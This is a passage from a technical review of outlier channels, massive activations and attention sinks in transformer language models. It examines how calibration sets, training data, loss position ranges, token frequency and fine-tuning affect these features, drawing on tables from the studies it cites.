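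Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, tested this on OPT-6.7B, LLaMA-7B, LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B and Cohere's 35-billion-parameter Command-R. Their calibration sets included ordinary web text, random punctuation marks, and the same 2,009 sentences translated into 205 languages.

OPT-6.7B was the only model whose performance depended strongly on the calibration sample. After 4-bit weight quantisation, its perplexity was markedly worse when the researchers had calibrated it on random punctuation, and its accuracy dropped severely when they had used text in most of the languages that do not use the Latin alphabet. Each of the five other models performed about equally well with every sample. With a method that quantises both weights and activations to eight bits, even OPT was insensitive to the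 choice of calibration language.

Paglieri and colleagues also measured activations in the unquantised models. All six had one or two main outlier channels and a few smaller ones. In OPT, the pattern of activations varied between languages, while in the newer models it stayed very similar. *DuQuant* (2024) reports that different calibration sets had only a minor effect on quantisation of LLaMA2-7B, and attributes outliers more to a model's weights than to its calibration data.

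Paglieri and colleagues describe Mistral-7B as nearly immune to outliers, while other groups found massive activations in it. These findings are compatible because Paglieri and colleagues examined the attention output projections and the last feed-forward matrices, not the residual stream. They also averaged over sequences, which can hide a value that is extreme at only one token.

Attention sinks are similarly stable across ordinary text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* compares 17 kinds of text from the Pile, a large training collection. These include patents, computer code, emails and parliamentary records, and the sink ratio hardly varies between them in GPT2-XL, Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-7B or LLaMA3-8B.

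When the researchers repeated a single random token throughout the text, the first-token sink ratio fell from 97.5% to zero in Mistral-7B and from 92.5% to zero in LLaMA2-7B. This happens because these models do not add position information to the hidden vector, so every copy of the token starts with the same vector. Attention then averages identical value vectors, which returns the same vector whatever the attention weights are. The feed-forward block also applies the same function at every position, so hidden states are identical across positions at every layer. If the first token has massive activations, so does every other token, and none stands out as a sink.

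Rotary encoding still makes attention scores depend on distance, but only within limits. If the product of the query and key lengths is at most $\xi$ (including the usual scaling), no token among $t$ copies can receive a share of attention greater than

$$\frac{e^{2\xi}}{e^{2\xi}+t-1}$$

This limit approaches zero as the text gets longer.

GPT2-XL kept a sink ratio of 62.3% on repeated tokens because it adds a learned vector for each position. Replacing the vector for position 1 with the one for position 5 reduced the first token's sink ratio to 0.2%. Swapping the two vectors made the fifth token the sink, with a ratio of 57.6%. The sink in this model therefore depends largely on the learned vector for the first position, not on which token is there.

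### Changing the training text moves the sink

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* also changes the training data itself. The researchers trained LLaMA-style models with about 60 million parameters, not counting the embeddings, on 5 billion tokens from the Pile. In some runs, they replaced tokens at the start of each training sequence with random tokens from the vocabulary:

| Random tokens in training | Sink ratio, first token | Sink ratio, second token |
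|---|---|---|
| none | 18.2% | – |
| first position | 27.0% | – |
| second position | 21.0% | – |
| first and second positions | 2.0% | 14.1% |

Randomising both positions moved most of the sink to the second token. With more random tokens, the sink tended to disappear. In other runs, every training sequence had the same token in the second or third position, and the sink always moved to that token.

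This is good evidence that training data can determine which token becomes a sink, because the architecture and optimiser stayed the same. The causal mask alone cannot explain this choice, because a fixed token in third position can evidently be a better sink than the first token. The smaller differences in the table, such as 18.2% against 21.0%, are harder to interpret without repeated runs.

The sink also disappeared when models were trained on less data. The researchers reduced the training set in stages from 5 billion tokens to 50 million, keeping the batch size and the number of training steps constant. Over 20,000 steps of about a million tokens each, training repeats the full set about four times and the smallest set about 400 times. Models trained on small sets also overfitted, but a further check indicated that overfitting was not why the sink disappeared.

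Training on too little varied text can therefore prevent attention sinks from forming, even in a pre-norm model with softmax attention and AdamW. The experiment measures only sinks, so it does not show whether the same is true of massive activations. The Shakespeare GPT developed large activations from a corpus of roughly a million characters, which suggests they may need less data than sinks.

### Training only on long contexts

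A language model normally learns to predict every token in a sequence, including those with very little text before them. Sun and colleagues (2026) changed this in their 7-billion-parameter models by counting the training loss only within a chosen range of positions:

| Positions that count | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 5,411 | 42.1% | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 4,442 | 46.3% | 10.6 |
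| 1 to 4,096 (baseline) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 42,365 | 8.0% | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 7,193 | 1.2% | 10.6 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 30,634 | 5.8% | 10.0 |

The maximum context length had little effect on sinks as long as training included short contexts. When the loss included only positions from 1,024 onwards, the sink ratio fell from 46% to 13%, while the largest activation grew tenfold and perplexity stayed the same. The same pattern appeared when the loss covered only positions 1,024 to 5,120 or 2,048 to 6,144. Each of these ranges contains about as many positions as the baseline, so having fewer predictions to learn from does not explain the result.

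Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with predictions from short contexts. This fits their view that sinks let heads ignore distant text, which is less useful to a model that never has to predict from short contexts.

Sun and colleagues calculate the sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens, but a model trained only from position 1,024 onwards has never had to make predictions that early in a text, so the ratio might miss sinks that its heads use at, say, position 3,000. The peak activation of 38,470 suggests that some token remains very unusual in these models, though it is unclear why the peak rose so much.

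Runs with equal sequence lengths used the same text, so this experiment changed the prediction task and not the corpus. It shows that the training distribution can matter a lot even when the architecture stays the same. Changing the range of positions moved the peak further than any optimiser setting that Sun and colleagues tried, including removing weight decay. Sinks became weaker while activations became larger, so a single effect of data on "outliers" would not explain both changes.

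### Channels that follow word frequency

A few words, such as "the" and "of", make up much of any ordinary text. Puccetti and colleagues linked this skew to outlier channels in BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that learn by filling in missing words. BERT, which normalises the residual stream after each block, has two outlier channels, 308 and 381. Both were disabled by setting 48 of the model's 110 million parameters to zero. This reduced BERT's accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 84.5% to 58.4%. Disabling two random channels had no effect.

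The size of the two outlier channels correlated much more strongly than that of random channels with how often the input token occurs in text similar to BERT's training data. The correlation was strongest in the middle layers for channel 381 and in the early layers for channel 308. The pattern remained without BERT's special start and separator tokens, which are very frequent and attract much of its attention.

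The correlation between token frequency and the outliers does not establish that frequency drives them, although the paper's title says it does. Frequent tokens also tend to carry little meaning, and either property could be responsible. No run in the study changed the frequencies to test whether the outliers would change too. However, certain rare characters fail to trigger massive activations in LLaMA and Qwen models, which also suggests a link to frequency.

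More recent models also have channels connected with frequency, but on the output side. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, gave eight models 50,000 passages from Wikipedia, each 100 words long, and asked for the next token. They looked for channels in the last layer whose median magnitude was within the top 1% of all values in that layer. They then set these channels to zero, or kept only these channels and set all the others to zero:

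| Model | Outlier channels | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, outliers removed | Accuracy, only outliers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
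| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Removing as many random channels as there are outlier channels never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. With only its 36 outlier channels left, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and used 195 different tokens, compared with 7,504 normally. With the outlier channels removed, it used 11,116 different tokens, and the correlation between how common a token is and how often the model predicts it fell from 0.70 to 0.53.

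The way the output layer works explains how a channel can do this. A model scores token $t$ by multiplying the last hidden vector $h$ by that token's row of the output matrix $U$:

$$z_t=\sum_j U_{tj}\,h_j$$

If channel $j$ always has a value near $c$, it adds about $c\,U_{tj}$ to the score of token $t$, much like a fixed bias. Making one token 1,000 times as likely as another takes a score difference of $\ln 1000\approx 6.9$. A channel with a value of 50 can provide this if the two tokens' entries in $U$ for that channel differ by 0.14. Models such as LLaMA have no separate bias term in the output layer, so a large, steady channel would be a convenient substitute.

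The measurements only partly fit this explanation, since using these channels for frequency is common but not universal. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier channels contribute about as much to the scores of the tokens they favour as the other 5,084 channels combined. In OPT-13B, however, the outlier channels' contributions add up to almost nothing, and removing these channels has little effect there or in Gemma-9B. StableLM-12B is also an exception, because removing its outlier channels makes it predict fewer distinct tokens.

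The results for BERT and the newer models also seem to conflict. BERT predicted frequent words more often when Puccetti and colleagues disabled its outlier channels, while most of the newer models predicted them less often. Macocco and colleagues point out that BERT is a different kind of model and that the two groups used different criteria. Puccetti and colleagues also disabled the channels in every layer, whereas Macocco and colleagues changed only the last layer. Disabling them in every layer may have damaged BERT so much that it defaulted to predicting common words.

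Most of the last-layer outlier channels are not outliers in earlier layers, so these results do not explain the persistent channels in the middle of a model. They also do not concern massive activations, since Macocco and colleagues found none in the last layer when they applied An and colleagues' criterion.

In a small network, what a large channel encodes can depend even more directly on the training data. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* trained a fully connected network on handwritten digits. Images of the same digit have large values in the same channels, and these channels differ between digits. The large values therefore reflect the categories in the data, whereas the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B stay in the same two channels whatever the text.

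To test the frequency explanation, one could train the same model on artificial text in which every token is equally common. If the last-layer outlier channels normally boost frequent tokens, they should not do so in this model, and any channels that serve only that purpose should not form. Swapping one natural corpus for another would be a poor test, because books, web pages and model-written stories all have a few very common words.

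## Whether outliers survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes a finished model, called the base model, whose outliers have already formed, and trains it for a much shorter time on new text, such as instructions and conversations. An and colleagues compared LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B with their Chat versions, and Mistral-7B with Mistral-7B-Instruct. The outliers stayed in the same places and kept nearly the same magnitudes, although attention outliers were weaker in some layers of Mistral-7B-Instruct. The comparison relies on plots, which could hide moderate changes in magnitude.

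### Base models and their chat versions

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* gives sink ratios for four pairs of models. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 texts through three Qwen2.5 base models and their Instruct versions, and recorded the largest activation in each model.

| Model | Measure | Base | Chat or Instruct |
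|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | sink ratio | 97.5% | 88.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B | sink ratio | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| LLaMA2-13B | sink ratio | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| LLaMA3-8B | sink ratio | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | largest activation | 7,968 | 7,968 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | largest activation | 13,248 | 13,312 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | largest activation | 30,848 | 22,144 |

Sinks in the LLaMA models hardly changed. In Mistral-7B, about 94 of the 1,024 heads no longer passed the threshold, a drop that agrees with An and colleagues' plots. Some of these heads may have changed very little, since a head counts as having lost its sink if its first token's share of attention falls from 31% to 29%. The input format may also matter, because Mistral's sinks depend on the start token, which the paper left out when testing its own small models.

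In Qwen2.5-7B, the largest activation rose by 64 after fine-tuning. Every peak in the table is exactly representable in the 16-bit format bf16, whose values near 13,000 are 64 apart, so the rise may be a single rounding step. The change in the 32-billion-parameter model is larger, but Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly affected the late layers and left the plateau in the middle almost unchanged. The base model also has a layer that peaks at 22,144, exactly the Instruct model's maximum. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have lowered a late spike without moving the plateau.

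Longer or broader training can change the magnitudes more. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a version that also processes images, peaks at 8,256, 38% below the text-only base model. The channels may be more stable than the magnitudes. The two image-and-text models built on Qwen2-7B have the same two massive channels, which probably survived separate image training in each model. The maximum magnitude alone cannot confirm that channels are stable, because it does not identify the channel.

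Chen and colleagues also measured pretraining checkpoints of Ling-mini. The model's largest activation rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. An increase of only 34% over 15 trillion tokens gives little reason to expect a large change from a short fine-tuning run.

### Reasoning-trained and distilled models

Models that write out long chains of reasoning go through heavier post-training than ordinary chat models, but the two that Mao and colleagues examined still develop massive activations in an early feed-forward block. Alibaba made the first, QwQ-32B, from Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made the second, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on text from its much larger R1 model.

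Mao and colleagues did not measure the base models, but other results allow a partial comparison. In the distilled Llama, the massive activations arise in the second layer, as they do in LLaMA3-8B. LLaMA3-8B also shares massive channels 788 and 1,384 with Llama-3.1-8B. In QwQ-32B, the massive activations arise in the fifth layer. Sun and colleagues (2026) also found the step-up block of Qwen2.5-14B in the fifth layer, but that model is a smaller sibling of the base model. Mao and colleagues list the channel that triggers the massive activations and the down-projection columns that produce them, so checking the base models for the same channel and columns would be a direct test.

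This distilled model started with Llama's weights, so it could have kept Llama's outliers rather than learned them from its teacher. A student with random starting weights would be a better test of whether outliers pass from one model to another.

It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning changed the outliers in GPT-OSS because OpenAI released only the post-trained models. Chen and colleagues measured a peak activation of 43,008 in gpt-oss-20b, which met Sun and colleagues' criterion for massive activations. Qiu and colleagues had found no massive activations in this family. The two groups used different texts and methods, and Qiu and colleagues averaged over layers, which can hide an extreme value in a single layer, but neither difference clearly explains such a large gap.

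### Fine-tuning for classification

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight small models on five yes/no tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They used four random seeds per task, which gave 20 fine-tuned versions of each model. They counted a channel as an outlier if its variance across sentences in the last layer was at least five times the average.

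This criterion finds channels whose values differ between sentences, so it could miss a massive activation, which is nearly constant and usually fades before the last layer. The results are therefore more relevant to last-layer outliers such as the frequency-related channels that Macocco and colleagues studied.

| Model | Outlier channels before | Outlier channels after | Largest variance before | Largest variance after |
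|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2 | 62 | 0.10 | 4.87 |
| ALBERT | 3 | 60 | 3.74 | 9.30 |
| DistilBERT | 3 | 25 | 0.04 | 4.68 |
| RoBERTa | 4 | 64 | 0.02 | 13.45 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 8 | 619.18 | 3,511.82 |
| Pythia-70M | 2 | 4 | 13.49 | 61.54 |
| Pythia-160M | 35 | 27 | 32.71 | 9.85 |
| Pythia-410M | 11 | 129 | 12.15 | 6.48 |

(The text of the paper gives 24 for DistilBERT after fine-tuning, not 25.)

GPT-2 kept the same three largest outlier channels after fine-tuning. The first four models, which read a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next token, acquired many new ones. Part of this increase comes from the counting method. A channel is counted after fine-tuning if it qualifies for any task or seed, so it has twenty fine-tuned models in which to qualify, compared with one pretrained model.

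Rudman and colleagues conclude that outliers from pretraining persist through fine-tuning, whatever the task or random seed. The evidence is good for GPT-2 but weaker for Pythia. In Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, no channel was an outlier in more than 70% of the fine-tuned versions, and Pythia-410M gained more outlier channels than any BERT-type model. BERT and DistilBERT had the same four most common outlier channels, but DistilBERT started from BERT's weights, so the match is also inherited.

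### How much one channel knows about the task

Rudman and colleagues also asked whether a fine-tuned model's highest-variance channel could do the task alone. If $x_\rho$ is the value of that channel and $\mu_\rho$ its mean over 500 training sentences, the rule is

$$\text{label}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_\rho>\mu_\rho+\epsilon\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They tried values of $\epsilon$ from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.5, with and without swapping the labels, and kept the combination that worked best on the training sentences. The table gives validation accuracy averaged over the five tasks.

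| Model | Full model | Highest-variance channel | Best single channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% | 82.2% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
| DistilBERT | 80.5% | 63.9% | 76.6% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% | 87.7% |
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% | 79.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2% | 65.8% | 67.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% | 81.9% |

In GPT-2, the value of a single channel predicts the answer nearly as well as all 768 channels together. The same is true of BERT, but the best channel is often not the one with the highest variance. On QNLI, a task about whether a passage answers a question, using only BERT's highest-variance channel lost 22.7% of the full model's accuracy, while using only the fifth-highest lost 0.56%. The last column somewhat overstates how well a single channel does, because the best of hundreds of channels scores well partly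 by chance.

In most models and tasks, channels with higher variance classified examples more accurately. This is partly expected, because separating two classes adds variance to a channel. If the classes are equally common and normally distributed, a channel that separates them with 92% accuracy has about three times as much variance overall as within each class. Many of the new outliers in BERT-type models may therefore be channels that learned to encode the task's labels during fine-tuning. Such outliers have little in common with those that formed before fine-tuning.

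The change in GPT-2 also fits this reading. Fine-tuning raised the variance of its outlier channels and lowered their mean. This made them less like constants and more like carriers of information, so a channel's function can change even when its index stays the same.

### Why fine-tuning leaves outliers in place

Massive activations depend on a small number of unusually large weights, including in mixture-of-experts models. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) traces the massive activations in one such model to three experts, one in each of three consecutive early layers. To remove the outliers, fine-tuning would have to change these weights a great deal or change their inputs.

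Adam-type optimisers are unlikely to change a large weight by much relative to its size, because each step moves any weight by roughly the learning rate at most. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* fine-tuned OLMo-1B on 2,251 questions, with batches of 16, three passes through the data and a learning rate of 0.0001. That is about 420 steps, so a weight could move by at most about 0.042 in total. The large weights the paper tracked average 0.206 and are about 58 times as large as their neighbours. The maximum movement is therefore 20% of a large weight but 12 times the size of a typical neighbour.

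Weight decay is also too slow to remove them. Each step of AdamW shrinks a weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay coefficient, so after $T$ steps decay alone leaves

$$w_T=w_0(1-\eta\lambda)^T\approx w_0\,e^{-\eta\lambda T}$$

With $\lambda=0.1$ and the pretraining learning rate of 0.0003 that Sun and colleagues used, weight decay would remove 26% of a weight over 10,000 steps, compared with 1% at a fine-tuning rate of 0.00001. A large SwiGLU output is roughly proportional to the product of a gate, an up-projection and a down-projection weight, so at the fine-tuning rate it would fall by about 3%. An outlier could therefore remain at the end of fine-tuning even if it no longer served any function.

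Studies of whole models also find limited change. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) compared Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 models with fine-tuned versions and found only small differences in which neurons were active. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model can still process activations inserted from its base model's middle layers, and that it then behaves more like the base model. Neither result is specifically about outliers, but the middle layers are where massive activations stay roughly constant in size.

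Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023), in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, showed that useful updates can also have very few degrees of freedom. They fine-tuned BERT normally, saved its weights along the way, and extracted the main directions in which each layer had moved. They then started again and trained only 32 numbers per layer (64 for one task), one for each direction, with no such restriction on the embeddings and the final classifier. The average score over eight tasks was 81.2, compared with 82.1 for ordinary fine-tuning and 72.5 for the same number of random directions. An update in few directions can still be large, so this is weaker evidence that outliers persist than the limits on step size are. The paper's "outlier dimensions" are weights with unusually large updates, not activations.

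In some models, massive activations should also survive fine-tuning because later layers depend on them. LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B broke down without these activations in Owen and colleagues' test, so gradients should oppose any change that weakens them much. Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B hardly suffered, so gradients would do little to preserve their massive activations, but these should decay slowly enough to survive anyway. All the fine-tuned models in An and colleagues' comparison come from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families, so it does not test models like Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B.

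### Removing outliers from a finished model

There is little evidence on whether further training could be used to remove outliers. The designs that prevent them, such as Dynamic Tanh, gated attention and Liang and colleagues' activation penalty, were in place from the start of pretraining.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* comes closest to testing whether outliers survive fine-tuning, because it changed the largest weights of a pretrained model, though its aim was to teach the model a task. The researchers trained different parts of OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which guessing scores about 25%. Some runs used LoRA, which freezes the original matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it.

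| Trained part of OLMo-1B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 60.7% |
| 100 largest weights | 25.3% |
| 4,096 largest weights | 26.3% |
| 4,096 random down-projection weights | 64.2% |
| attention matrices, with LoRA | 66.9% |
| down-projections, with LoRA | 68.8% |

Training only the largest weights destroyed the model's ability, even though they changed by just 8.2% on average. Also training the eight neighbours of each large weight did not help. The paper's proposed explanation is curvature. A super weight multiplies an unusually large intermediate value. If that value is $M$ times the usual size, the loss curves about $M^2$ times more sharply around the weight. Adam's rescaling offsets one factor of $M$ in the gradient, but a step of ordinary size still has $M$ times the usual effect on the output.

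These runs leave open whether training can remove outliers safely. OLMo-1B has only two published super weights, so most of the 100 or 4,096 weights must have been other large ones. The run with random weights used only one seed. Large weights might shrink safely if the rest of the model could adapt at the same time, but these runs froze the rest of the model. The paper also reports that super weights changed by only −0.03% on average under LoRA, but those runs updated only the attention matrices and could not train the super weights directly.

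Further training can also undo a disturbance to an outlier. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* found that LoRA fine-tuning restored LLaMA2-7B's super weight to within 0.0001 of its original value. A layer without a super weight recovered similarly, so the restoration may not be specific to outliers. After McClendon and colleagues artificially enlarged the top channels in their small model, further training removed most of the increase.

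A more promising approach might be to give the model a substitute for its massive activations first. Models that rely on these activations seem to depend on their constant effect, but not necessarily on the large values in the residual stream. A learned sink in each attention head could supply that effect while training gradually shrinks the step-up weights.

### Whether persistence points to architecture

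An and colleagues infer from their comparison that outliers are not artefacts of fine-tuning and have "a structural origin rooted in the Transformer architecture". They are right about fine-tuning, since the base models already had outliers. But the comparison does not establish that the architecture is the cause. The optimiser, training corpus or random seed can also affect the weights during pretraining, and a short fine-tuning run that barely changes the large weights will preserve those effects whatever their source.

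In terms of probability, evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first:

$$\frac{P(\text{architecture}\mid\text{persistence})}{P(\text{other cause}\mid\text{persistence})}=\frac{P(\text{persistence}\mid\text{architecture})}{P(\text{persistence}\mid\text{other cause})}\times\frac{P(\text{architecture})}{P(\text{other cause})}$$

Outliers should survive fine-tuning under either explanation, so the first factor on the right is close to 1 and the odds hardly move.

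The architecture cannot explain why LLaMA2-7B has massive activations in channel 1,415 rather than another, yet the Chat version has them in the same channel. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* proposes using the directions behind extreme tokens as signatures that identify a model. These signatures are useful because they differ even between models with the same design.

Further training would be more informative if it changed a suspected cause and lasted long enough for the weights to respond. One could continue training an ordinary model with Muon, or take the outlier-free model that Park and colleagues trained with Muon and continue with Adam. If outliers appeared in the second case, that would point to the optimiser, and if they didn't, that would point to the architectural changes in the model's original recipe. Ordinary chat tuning changes neither the optimiser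 nor the architecture, and its learning rate is usually too low to show whether pretraining conditions still sustain the outliers.

Chat versions also add little evidence that architecture causes outliers. LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-7B-Chat share one pretraining run, so they count as one independent case of outliers forming. The same is true of QwQ-32B and its base model.
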